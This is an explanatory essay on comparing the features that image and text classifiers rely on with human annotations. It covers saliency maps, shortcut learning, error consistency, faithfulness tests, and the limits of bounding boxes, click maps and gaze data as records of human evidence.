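# Measuring whether image and text classifiers rely on the same features as people

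## What is compared, and why accuracy is not enough

An image or text classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "snowmobile" or "positive review", to a photograph or a passage of text. Most classifiers today learn to do this from labelled examples, and developers usually judge them by accuracy, the share of new examples they label correctly. Accuracy doesn't show which parts of the input led to the label. Researchers therefore compare the pixels or words that matter most to the model with those that people mark as relevant. They call the degree of match "alignment". The term here refers only to relying on the same input features for a decision, not to agreeing on the label or on values.

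*Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) describes two cases in which a model is right for a doubtful reason. In one, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, correctly labels a picture "snowmobile", but the pixels that mattered most to this output cover a helmet. Snowmobile riders wear helmets, so the helmet is decent evidence, but a parked snowmobile may have no rider. In the other, a network correctly predicts the aroma score in a review from the site BeerAdvocate, but one of the words it relied on is "zilch", which the reviewer wrote about the taste. Boggust and colleagues suspect that aroma scores correlate with the other scores in the data, so words about other aspects of the beer still help predict aroma. The network would presumably predict the wrong aroma score for a beer that smells wonderful but has no taste.

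(Strictly speaking, the beer model is not a classifier, since it outputs a number between 0 and 1. Boggust and colleagues count the output as correct if it falls within 0.05 of the reviewer's score, and from there the comparison runs as it does for labels.)

Both cases involve two sets of features. The annotated set, G, holds the pixels or words that people marked as relevant to the label. For a photograph, G is often everything inside a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the labelled object. For a review, G holds the words that indicate sentiment. The beer annotators marked whole sentences separately for each aspect, so "zilch" falls outside G when the aspect is aroma. Everything outside G is context, even if it is good evidence.

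The salient set, S, comes from a saliency method, which scores each input feature by its importance to the model's output. Some methods calculate how much a small change in a pixel would change the output. LIME, the method used in the helmet example, runs the model on many altered copies of the image and fits a simpler model to the results. These scores are continuous, so researchers have to choose a cut-off to turn them into a set. For the photographs, Boggust and colleagues kept the five patches with the largest positive effect. For the reviews, they added words in order of impact until the network could make its original prediction from those words with 85% confidence.

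### What a test score cannot separate

The helmet may be a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. A toy example in the paper shows why a good test score does not rule out a shortcut. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. Developers normally test a classifier on images from the same source as the training images, where all three rules work. The network had learned position, so its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers moved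 the shapes.

More test images of the old kind would not have helped, because the three rules agree on all of them. The same problem occurs with real classifiers. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others.

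On this definition, a rule is a shortcut if it fails where the intended rule would hold, not merely if it looks odd to a human observer. The helmet is therefore only a suspected shortcut until someone tests the model on snowmobiles without helmets and helmets without snowmobiles. The definition also depends on what the intended rule is, which Geirhos and colleagues concede is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have clear expectations.

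### Agreeing on labels and agreeing on evidence

Checking whether the model and people make the same mistakes might reveal a difference in reasoning without saliency maps. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) developed a measure for this, called error consistency, in *Beyond accuracy*. Two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, they will agree on a share of p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of the images by chance. Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A value of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means that the errors fall on exactly the same images.

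The correction for chance matters a good deal. As *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) points out, two observers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of cases, even if they never get the same case wrong. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly below chance.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with sixteen standard image networks on altered pictures: line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks agreed with one another about which images were hard more than people did. Error consistency between networks and people was close to zero on the line drawings and the mixed images. This is decent evidence that networks and people use different strategies, but the measure is noisy. *Quantifying Uncertainty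 in Error Consistency* (2025) put confidence intervals on it and concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that the measure is too unstable to distinguish one model from another.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann argue that similar outputs are necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, different algorithms that always return the same sorted list. Likewise, two observers can agree on every label, and err on the same images, while using different evidence.

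*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar case. It compares a deep network with an older kind of classifier, which summarises local patches of an image in a single list of numbers called a Fisher vector. On photographs of sheep, the deep network was far ahead, with an average precision of 74% against 50%. On boats the two were much closer, at 77% and 71%, but saliency maps suggested that they relied on different features. Most of the relevance fell on the boat for the deep network and on the water underneath for the Fisher vector classifier.

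Comparing errors and comparing evidence therefore measure different things. Error consistency requires only responses to the same images, with no saliency method or annotated regions, but it does not indicate what the model relied on. Comparing S with G does point to particular pixels and words, though it requires more assumptions.

### Where the comparison came from

The parts of this comparison have separate origins. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had annotators highlight "rationales", the words in a film review that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it. They wanted to train a classifier, not audit a finished one, and with the largest training set the rationales raised its accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Bach and colleagues measured the use of context by dividing the average relevance of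 pixels outside a bounding box by the average relevance of pixels inside it. A demonstration at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 introduced *Shared Interest*, for images only, to check that models are right "for the right reasons". A fuller version followed in 2021, and the paper that Boggust and colleagues published at CHI 2022, a conference on human-computer interaction, applied one set of measures to both photographs and reviews.

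### Four inferences in a row

To get from two sets of features to a suspicion about a model, an analyst has to accept four claims:

1. The annotation stands for what people rely on.
2. The saliency map stands for what the model relies on.
3. The overlap between the two measures alignment.
4. A gap between them signals a possible shortcut.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold.

A bounding box records where an object is, which may not be what a person uses to recognise it. Boggust and colleagues note that a person may need only the face to identify a dog, but may need to see a rink or a player to recognise a round black object as a hockey puck. In both cases, a model that used the same evidence as a person would match the box poorly.

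The saliency map raises a harder problem, because people may find it convincing even when it is inaccurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper describes a hypothetical tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this tool than without it, since the sensible-looking highlights would come with the correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model works.

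Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Human judgement measures plausibility. A large overlap between the saliency map S and the human annotations G therefore makes the map plausible, but is no evidence that it is faithful. The analyst needs separate grounds for trusting the map before treating the overlap as a finding about the model.

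Two common tests are meant to supply those grounds. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven text datasets with human rationales, defines both using the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Comprehensiveness measures how much deleting the marked words lowers that probability. A large drop suggests that the words mattered. Sufficiency measures how much deleting everything else lowers it, so a small drop suggests that the marked words are enough by themselves.

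DeYoung and colleagues ran these tests on three ways of scoring words: gradients, LIME, and attention weights, which some networks compute internally to weight the words of a text. Attention agreed best with the human rationales on five of the seven datasets, but came last on comprehensiveness on all seven. For film reviews, attention scored 0.417 for agreement and 0.129 for comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.280 and 0.187. On those five datasets, choosing the saliency method that best matched the annotators would have meant choosing the one whose top words made the least difference to the model. On the other two, LIME did better than attention on both measures.

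The tests also have problems. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, applied sufficiency to the words that people had marked, which tests whether the model can reach its decision from G, the human evidence, alone. In one film review, the model was more confident of a positive verdict from the marked words "the greatest family-oriented" than from the whole text. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency largely captures the effect of the surrounding words and is informative only in relative terms. Deleting words also leaves broken sentences, on which models may behave irregularly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and the available tests rest on different assumptions. In MIT News' *Does this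 artificial intelligence think like a human?*, Angie Boggust said that the comparison is only as good as the saliency methods it uses.

Even when the annotation and the saliency map are both sound, the overlap score can mislead. In its simplest form, this score is the share of features that the two have in common. Boggust and colleagues found that saliency methods that produce continuous regions often score higher than those that produce scattered pixels. They advise against comparing scores across methods, because the same model can look more or less aligned depending on the method.

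A gap can have causes other than a shortcut. Boggust and colleagues showed a dermatologist a model that classifies skin lesions, with an outline of each lesion as G. In some images the model also relied on the skin around the lesion. The dermatologist found these cases especially interesting because cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible border. The gap might have been a flaw in the model or a sign that it had picked up something useful. In the beer reviews, some gaps arose because the annotations were incomplete or wrong.

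A shortcut can also produce no gap in accuracy on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. Standard networks label it an elephant because they rely on texture and largely ignore overall shape. On an ordinary photograph of an elephant, relying on texture gives the right label, and the texture lies inside the bounding box.

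## Deciding whether an annotation can stand for human reasoning

Boggust and colleagues define G as the features "important to a human's decision as indicated by a ground truth annotation". But for their photographs, G is a bounding box, which may not match what a person relies on. Whether the box is usable depends on which of two claims the analyst wants to make.

### What people use and what a model may use

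An annotation can be read as a descriptive claim that people rely on the marked features to decide, or as a normative claim that a model may rely on those features and should not rely on others. Experiments on people can show that the descriptive claim is false, but they cannot settle the normative claim, which depends on what counts as good evidence where the model will be used.

If an annotator draws a box of 10,000 pixels around a dog in a photograph, and a model relies on 1,500 of those pixels, all on the dog's face, the overlap is 15%. Overlap here means the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. An analyst who treats the box as a description of the pixels people use will conclude that the model and people rely on quite different evidence. But people may need only the face. If they use 2,000 pixels of it, including the model's 1,500, the overlap between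 what the model uses and what people use is 75%.

An analyst who treats the box as a norm has no reason to worry about the 15% overlap, because the box permits any evidence on the dog and the model used only pixels inside it. Relying on pixels outside the box, such as a lead or a lawn, would count against the model. Since the overlap score can be low either for that reason or because the model relies on only part of the dog, the analyst also needs to know what share of the model's evidence lies outside the box. A box can therefore be a decent norm even if it poorly describes the evidence people use, but a low score is evidence that the model differs from people only if the box describes that evidence well.

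Boggust and colleagues showed a dermatologist a skin lesion classifier that, in some images, relied on artifacts in the picture rather than on the lesion. These artifacts occur only in the dataset's benign images, so they predict the label there, but in a clinic they could also appear next to a melanoma. We can therefore call them bad evidence based on a norm for how lesions should be diagnosed, without studying how dermatologists actually look at lesions. The dermatologist tolerated a few cases of reliance on irrelevant features, but after seeing how many there were, said "I would discard the model."

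Norms can also be too strict or too lenient. The lesion outline was too strict because it excluded the surrounding skin, which may contain cancerous cells. The marked sentences in the beer reviews were too lenient. A researcher who went through the reviews annotated for appearance found a correct prediction that relied only on the word "beautiful". The word was inside the marked text, but the researcher didn't think general praise should be enough to distinguish appearance from the beer's other aspects.

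Even an accurate record of human reasoning may be a bad standard for a model. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, cites research on admission decisions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences that came from illegitimate factors such as race. An accurate record of their reasoning would include race, which a model should not use. Tan also points out that some labels, such as a tweet's popularity or a medical treatment's effect, come from outside human judgement. People may not be able to predict these labels well, so there is little reason to hold a model to the evidence they would use.

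### Six conditions for the descriptive use

Anyone who wants to say that a model relies on the same evidence as people needs the descriptive claim. It holds only under six conditions:

1. The researchers asked annotators for the evidence, not for the object's outline.
2. People can decide from the marked features alone, and would struggle with much less.
3. Nothing outside the marked features helps people decide.
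4. People can report what moved them.
5. Annotators agree with one another, or the dataset keeps their disagreement.
6. People and the model answer the same question at the same level of detail.

Bounding boxes fail the condition about instructions because annotators are asked to outline the whole object. People mark different regions when researchers ask for the evidence they use to recognise it. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used ClickMe, a collection of maps from a game in which players select the parts of a picture they believe are important for recognising the object. Players favoured parts of the face on animals, and on other objects they favoured the parts that make the object usable, such as the blade of a shovel.

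Requests for evidence also differ. Tan compares two sets of instructions for annotating sentiment. Zaidan and colleagues asked for only the most important words and phrases, whereas another team asked for all words that reflect the sentiment. In a long review with one decisive sentence and a dozen mild complaints, Zaidan's annotators might mark a few words and the other team's several dozen. Researchers also reuse marks that people made for another purpose. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets, gives the example of MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset whose creators collected the marked sentences to check that each question required reasoning over several sentences. Researchers can check for these differences by reading the annotation guidelines.

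The dog's face is a problem for the second condition, because a box around the whole dog contains far more evidence than people need to recognise it. To find out how much more, researchers can show people smaller and smaller parts of the marked region until they start to make mistakes. The same problem occurs in text. The beer annotators marked whole sentences, which include words like "the" and "of", so a model that ignores those words will seem to use only part of the human evidence.

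Marks can also cover too little of the text. In an example from Wiegreffe and Marasović, people judge whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes a shirtless man in white shorts, and the second says a man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk. The correct answer is that the first sentence leaves this open. A reader who sees only the marked words in the second sentence, "man" and "running on the sidewalk", can't tell that.

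A tight box around a hockey puck fails the third condition because it leaves out the rink and the players. Researchers can test for this by showing people the object with and without its surroundings, or by covering the object and asking what is underneath. If the surroundings improve people's answers, the annotation is an incomplete description of how they recognize the object. It may still be the right standard for a model, for instance if the model has to find pucks in a shop.

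The second and third conditions conflict because evidence is often redundant. People can recognise a dog from its face alone, and probably from its body alone. Marking only the face leaves out evidence that people could use, and marking the whole dog includes more than anyone needs. Few annotations can strictly satisfy both conditions. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, typical instructions for marking text encourage annotators to mark a short passage that is enough for the label, rather than all the evidence. In one of their examples, a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to waste any more words on it. Either the two quoted words or the refusal would be enough to show the verdict. If a model relied only on the refusal, its evidence would not overlap with an annotation of those two words, even though any reader would accept that evidence.

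Disagreement between annotators limits how well any model can match them. Fel and colleagues measured this disagreement for ClickMe by randomly splitting the players into two halves, 1,000 times over, and comparing the halves' importance maps. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two maps rank all pixels in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The average was 0.66. They divide each network's correlation with people by this human ceiling, so a raw correlation of 0.33 becomes a score of 0.5.

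Calculating a ceiling requires more than one set of marks. Wiegreffe and Marasović list four datasets whose creators collected several annotations per example but released only one, including the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a widely used set of film review sentences. HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, includes three annotations per example, so its users can see which words only one annotator marked.

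The last condition fails when people's annotations and the model's prediction address different questions. Boggust and colleagues show a photograph labeled "moped" that the model classifies as "church", relying on a church in the background. ImageNet gives the photograph only one label, and people's annotations cover only the moped. The overlap is low because the model classified another object, which is a different failure from relying on odd evidence to recognize a moped.

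The level of detail in the labels also matters. Their network chooses among 1,000 labels, many of which are dog breeds. A person who marks the face as evidence for "dog" has done an easier task than the network, which has to distinguish, say, an otterhound from a whippet and may need the coat or build to do so. Some labels have no evidence to mark. Tan gives the example of detecting personal attacks in online comments, where "no personal attack" means that the text contains no evidence of one. To check that people and the model are doing the same task, researchers can have people choose from the model's list of labels before marking their evidence.

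### Whether people can report what moved them

Even annotators who understand the instructions may be wrong about their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the classic source for this concern, describes a study in which 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. All four pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had any effect when interviewers asked about it directly.

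In another of their experiments, which comes close to marking evidence in a text, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib, some without a description of the baby, and some without either. Leaving out these passages had no detectable effect on the emotional impact students reported, with average ratings differing by less than 0.10 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read the crib passage said it increased the impact. As annotators, they would presumably have highlighted a passage that made no detectable difference to their response.

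Students who had not read the passages predicted almost the same effects as those who had. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people answer such questions from general theories about what would plausibly affect them, not by observing their own minds. They think these answers are correct only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. They say people have almost no conscious awareness of how perception works, so it would be absurd to ask someone how far they relied on converging parallel lines to judge depth. An annotator who marks a dog's face may also be applying a theory that faces make animals recognisable, although this theory may well be true.

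Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found that people can give reasons for choices they did not make. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers included those reported later. Some gave reasons that fitted only the rejected face, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces as specific, emotional and confident as those for genuine choices. Johansson and colleagues call the effect "choice blindness".

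These experiments show that annotators' reports can be wrong, but they don't give an estimate of how often the regions marked in photographs and reviews are wrong. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no better than the participants'. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and the students may have guessed what the experimenter wanted to hear. Attractiveness also has no correct answer, so participants had less to check their reasons against than someone who labels a dog. Recognising an object in plain view is closer to the situation in which Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right, because the influential feature is often noticeable and plausible.

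The psychological debate is still open. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study confuse the causes of a decision with the decision process, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. Even if this is right, it does little for annotation, because the analyst wants to know which features of the input caused the label. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is more helpful. In five studies, participants chose between options with several attributes, as people do when renting a home, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers compared these reports with the process that a computational model inferred from the choices. Morris describes the result as a challenge to the view that people have limited insight into how they decide. However, weighing up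 attributes is slower and more deliberate than recognising a dog, so good insight into one doesn't guarantee good insight into the other.

An annotation can be treated as marking evidence from which someone could reach the label, rather than as a record of how the annotator reached it. Tan draws a similar distinction between evidence and mechanism. Highlighted words identify relevant parts of the input but don't explain how they lead to the label. Treating annotations this way avoids much of the problem of inaccurate self-reports, because annotators can be wrong about which features influenced them and still be right about which features are enough to reach the label. Other people can check whether the marked features are enough by trying to label the input from those features alone.

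I think this reply works, but the evidence people could use is not always the evidence they do use. If a model and an annotator pick different features, and either set would be enough for the decision, the mismatch does not show that the model and people decide differently. Showing that requires a test of behaviour. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes the same point about language models that write reasons for human decisions, arguing that plausible reasons are not evidence of what produced a decision. For claims about which information people attended to, Wang suggests tests such as tracking their gaze or masking some of the information.

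### Showing people only the marked pixels

Fel and colleagues ran a masking experiment with 199 participants recruited online. The experiment used 200 ImageNet photographs, 100 of animals and 100 of vehicles. The human evidence came from Clicktionary, a smaller predecessor of ClickMe in which both players are people.

For each photograph, a program started from the pixel players had found most important and grew a connected region outwards, favouring more important pixels. It revealed between 1% and 100% of the important pixels and hid everything else behind noise made by scrambling the photograph. At each percentage, every image showed the same number of pixels. The revealed region was always in the centre, and all images were in greyscale, so that participants could not use location or colour to guess the answer. Each participant saw only one masked version of any photograph.

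Participants saw the image for 400 milliseconds and pressed a key to indicate whether it showed an animal. They had to answer within 550 milliseconds according to the paper's main text, or 650 according to its appendix, so they had little time to reason about the picture. Fel and colleagues wanted to capture the first rapid phase of human vision, which today's networks are more likely to resemble.

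The networks received the same masked images. Their outputs covered ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and the researchers recorded "animal" if the most probable label was an animal. People answering quickly make mistakes even on whole pictures, so Fel and colleagues measured each observer's accuracy relative to its accuracy on the unmasked photographs. They plotted one curve for people and one for each network, showing how quickly accuracy rose as more of the important pixels became visible.

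A standard vision transformer, a common type of image network, was less efficient than people at turning the visible features into correct answers. A vision transformer trained to match ClickMe maps came closer to the human curve. Among networks without this training, the closest match to people was BagNet33, which classifies images from small local patches and reaches only 63.0% accuracy on ImageNet. This fits a wider trade-off the researchers found between accuracy and similarity to people.

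Fel and colleagues also ran the experiment because two observers can find the same region important without using it in the same way. One might recognise a dog's face from the arrangement of eyes and nose, and the other from the texture of the fur. The results suggest that this matters in practice. Among networks without special training, agreement with the Clicktionary maps did not significantly predict how closely a network's curve matched the human one (correlation 0.21). Agreement with the ClickMe maps predicted it only moderately (correlation 0.51). A good overlap score is therefore limited evidence that a network decides as people do, even when the marks are sound.

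The experiment is stronger evidence about people than the marks alone, because it does not depend on anyone's insight into their own mind. A mark records an annotator's opinion that certain pixels would help. In the experiment, other people had to decide using only those pixels, and the researchers recorded whether they were right. If the annotators had merely marked what they thought ought to matter, as the students did with the crib passage, low accuracy could have revealed the mistake.

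Fel and colleagues' comparison leaves some of the six conditions untested. It tests people and networks on the same marked pixels but doesn't compare those pixels with an equal number of unmarked ones, so it cannot show that the marked pixels are better evidence than the rest of the object, or that nothing else helps. Testing whether anything else helps would require hiding the marked region and showing people everything else. "Animal or not" is also a much coarser question than ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and a region that is enough to tell a border collie from a school bus may not be enough to tell the collie from another breed.

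### Checking a dataset that someone else annotated

- Decide whether the analysis needs a description of people or only a norm. For a norm, ask someone who knows the task which evidence outside the marks is acceptable and which evidence inside them is not.
- Find the exact instructions. Check whether annotators marked the object, all the evidence, or just enough of it, and whether they did so for this task or another one.
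- Check the dataset's current status. Wiegreffe and Marasović left BeerAdvocate, the source of the beer reviews, out of their survey because it had been retracted.
- Look for several annotations per example. If there is only one, have a second person mark a sample and calculate how well the two agree.
- Show a few new people the marked features alone, and show others everything except those features. Have both groups choose from the model's own labels. If the first group does well and the second does badly, the marks are a reasonable description of the evidence people need.
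- Set aside labels that have no positive evidence to mark, such as "no personal attack", before calculating any overlap.

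## Image annotations: boxes, outlines, clicks and gaze

For photographs, G usually comes from marks that people made for another purpose. Boxes and outlines record where an object is, click maps record which parts people think would help someone recognise it, and gaze maps record where people looked. Other datasets replace marks with people's judgements of which visual features a model may use.

### Bounding boxes

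Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, drew ImageNet's boxes. In the process described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), one worker drew a box around a single instance of the labelled object, another checked the box, and a third checked that every instance had one. The box had to be as small as possible while including all visible parts of the object, so if a person's legs were hidden, it contained only the torso.

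These boxes mark locations accurately. The researchers checked 200 images from each of ten categories and found that 97.9% of the images had a box around every instance and 99.2% of the boxes were visibly tight. If a box is a poor proxy for human reasoning, careless drawing is rarely the cause.

*The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) reports that a box took a median of 42 seconds, with 25.5 spent on drawing and the rest on the two checks. Drawing is slow because the corners of a box often lie outside the object, so workers have to keep adjusting them. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017) proposes that workers instead click on the object's highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost points, which are enough to define the box. Open Images, a later collection of photographs, used this method for 90% of its boxes, and drawing took 7.4 seconds on average.

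Because of the cost, only 523,966 of ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images have boxes, and the number of boxed images per category ranges from 91 to 1,268. All 50,000 validation images have boxes, so they are the obvious choice for comparing S with G, especially as models don't normally train on them.

In PASCAL VOC, the smaller collection that Bach and colleagues used, annotators boxed every object in any of its 20 categories. ImageNet has boxes only for objects with the image's single label, which is why the church behind the moped has none. If "church" and "moped" were both PASCAL VOC categories, the church would have its own box, and an analyst could see that the model had picked a different object. Pictures with several objects are common in PASCAL VOC. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) gives an average of 2.5 objects per image for the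 2007 edition.

Several objects with the same label cause a different problem. If a photograph shows five dogs of similar size, G consists of five boxes. A model that relies on one dog will seem to miss four fifths of the evidence, although one dog is enough for the label.

Boxes also contain background. Bach and colleagues warn about slim objects at an angle, such as an aeroplane during lift-off. A rectangle ten times as long as it is wide fills its box completely when level, but only about 17% of it when tilted by 45 degrees. A classifier that relied on the sky inside the box would get credit for relying on the aeroplane.

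The ImageNet challenge's organisers introduced boxes in 2011 to test whether algorithms had learned the appearance of the object rather than its context. Boxes can serve the same purpose here, provided the object has clear boundaries. The organisers dropped categories such as "New Zealand beach" because they were too hard to localise.

### Outlines

An outline follows the object's edge, so an outline of an aeroplane leaves out the surrounding sky. COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, has hand-made outlines of 2.5 million objects in more than 328,000 images. Russakovsky and colleagues considered it infeasible to outline objects in ImageNet's more than one million images.

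A program can do some of the tracing. The four points from extreme clicking lie on the object's edge. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* reports that a standard outlining program produced outlines with 2% to 4% better overlap when it started from these points instead of a box. The exact edge of G then depends partly on the program, which matters little for an elephant but more for a bicycle.

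Outlines still record only location. Boggust and colleagues, for example, used outlines of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) as G for a classifier that has to distinguish melanomas from benign lesions. Someone tracing a lesion would draw the same line whatever the diagnosis, so the outline cannot show which part of the lesion indicates melanoma. It can show only that a model relied on something outside the lesion, which may still be legitimate evidence.

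### Click maps

*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) used an online game called Clicktionary to find out which parts of an object people use to recognise it. In each round, a teacher saw a photograph and a student saw a blank screen. The teacher moved the mouse over the parts that seemed most useful for recognising the object, and small squares of the photograph appeared on the student's screen. Once the teacher had started, squares kept appearing under the cursor until the student typed the right name. Each square had to be close to the previous one, which stopped teachers from scattering squares or drawing hints. Pairs that needed fewer squares ranked higher on a scoreboard, and the players swapped roles after each round. The map for an image is the average number of squares at each pixel across all pairs.

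A round of the game normally ends only when a second person, the student, recognises the object from the revealed parts, so those parts are usually sufficient for recognition. Students could also skip an image, with a penalty of 100 squares. But the student only had to type "dog" for a border collie, while an ImageNet classifier has to name the breed. The maps may also include pixels that were revealed only because they lay between useful parts.

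Clicktionary takes a lot of people's time. In the first experiment, 46 players spent about 20 minutes each to cover 110 images, or roughly eight minutes of player time per image. The second had 14 players and took about two and a half minutes per image. The two experiments produced maps for 200 ImageNet photographs.

Finding two players at the same time was too difficult on a larger scale, so Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning What and Where to Attend*, replaced the student with a neural network. In this version, ClickMe, the player sees a photograph with its category written above it and paints the parts most informative for recognising that category. The network receives only those parts, though each patch is roughly double the size the player painted. The round ends when the correct label is among the network's top five predictions, or after seven seconds. Players earned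 more points the sooner the network succeeded, and top scorers won gift cards. Over eight months in 2017, 1,235 people produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images.

#### What the network partner does to the map

Fel and colleagues identify the partner as VGG16, a standard image classifier. ClickMe maps are meant to show what helps people recognize images, but players earned points for helping VGG16. If players learned what VGG16 responds to, the maps would partly describe VGG16, and comparing another network with the maps would partly mean comparing it with VGG16.

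Linsley and colleagues argue that players did not do this. For the 200 most active players, the network answered correctly in 53.64% of rounds in the first half of their games and 53.61% in the second, so they apparently didn't learn with practice what it responded to. Players also didn't know how the game revealed their painted regions to the network. On ten images that appeared in both games, ClickMe and Clicktionary maps had a rank correlation of 0.59. Maps from the first two Clicktionary experiments, which had only human players, had a correlation of 0.55 with each other on the same images.

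This is decent evidence about where players painted, although it comes from only ten images, and weaker evidence about how much they painted. If VGG16 recognised one object after a second and another not at all, the first map would hold one second of painting and the second map seven. The size of G therefore depends partly on the network. VGG16 also failed in roughly half of all rounds, and the researchers kept those maps. For these rounds, there is no evidence from the game that a person or a machine could recognise the object from the painted parts alone.

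#### What players painted

Besides animal faces and shovel blades, players favoured the fronts of objects, and on vehicles they often chose engines, cockpits and wheels. They painted the face even on snakes, where it is not prominent. Fel and colleagues found that people selected less context than networks relied on.

The maps suggest that people rarely think context is the quickest way to recognize an object, but they don't show that people ignore it. Players were racing a clock, so if a dog's face was enough, they had no reason to paint the lawn as well. Context may still help people when the object is small, blurred or partly hidden.

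Players agreed with one another fairly well. Fel and colleagues split the players into two halves and found an average correlation of 0.66 between the halves' maps. Linsley and colleagues compared single players and found a correlation of 0.58 between two people who painted the same image, and 0.18 between two who painted different images. The correlation for different images may arise because players tend to paint near the centre of a picture, a bias that an overlap score has to take into account.

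In Clicktionary, the two halves of the players agreed more closely, at 0.88 in the first experiment and 0.79 in the second. Its maps average over many more people than those in ClickMe, which has only 2.4 maps per image on average, so a mismatch on one ClickMe image may reflect one player's habits. Clicktionary is better suited to examining a few images closely, while ClickMe is more useful for averages over thousands of images.

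The same model can score well against click maps and poorly against outlines. Linsley and colleagues trained a network to match ClickMe maps, and on new ImageNet photographs it matched players' maps 89% as well as players matched one another. On COCO photographs, the overlap between the regions it weighted most heavily and the outlines of the objects was only 0.26. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the photographs differ. But the network tended to pick out faces and tails, and a model that does so will score poorly against an outline of the whole animal.

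### Gaze

A click map still depends on what players believe is useful. An eye tracker records fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one point, along with their order and length, without asking people to explain anything. Researchers usually blur the fixations into a heatmap, giving more weight to longer ones. Eye tracking requires special equipment and is expensive on a large scale, so some datasets use mouse movements instead. The best known, SALICON, covers 10,000 images that people explored without a particular task.

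Gaze data avoids the problem of inaccurate self-reports, but it can miss features people use and include ones they don't. Someone staring at a black disc may recognise it as a hockey puck because of the rink at the edge of their vision, but the gaze map would mark the puck and leave out the rink. Someone else may look at a face in the crowd because faces attract attention, then label the picture "ice hockey" because of the goal.

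In a third Clicktionary experiment, Linsley and colleagues compared the players' maps with SALICON maps of the same images. The correlation was only 0.14, although maps from two halves of the players correlated with each other at 0.85. The two kinds of map therefore differ, but this comparison doesn't show which one marks better evidence.

The ClickMe researchers compared their maps with SALICON maps by giving 120 people about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal. One group saw only the pixels that ranked highest in ClickMe maps, and the other saw only those that ranked highest in SALICON maps. Both kinds of map marked the same number of pixels in each picture. The ClickMe group reached its best accuracy when 6% of the picture was visible, while the SALICON group needed the whole picture to reach its best.

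This experiment also partly answers the worry about VGG16, because people did the recognising. It compares the marked pixels with an equal number of others, which Fel and colleagues' masking experiment did not do. However, the comparison may slightly understate how useful gaze is, because SALICON's viewers had no task. They might have looked at more useful parts of the images if they had been looking for animals.

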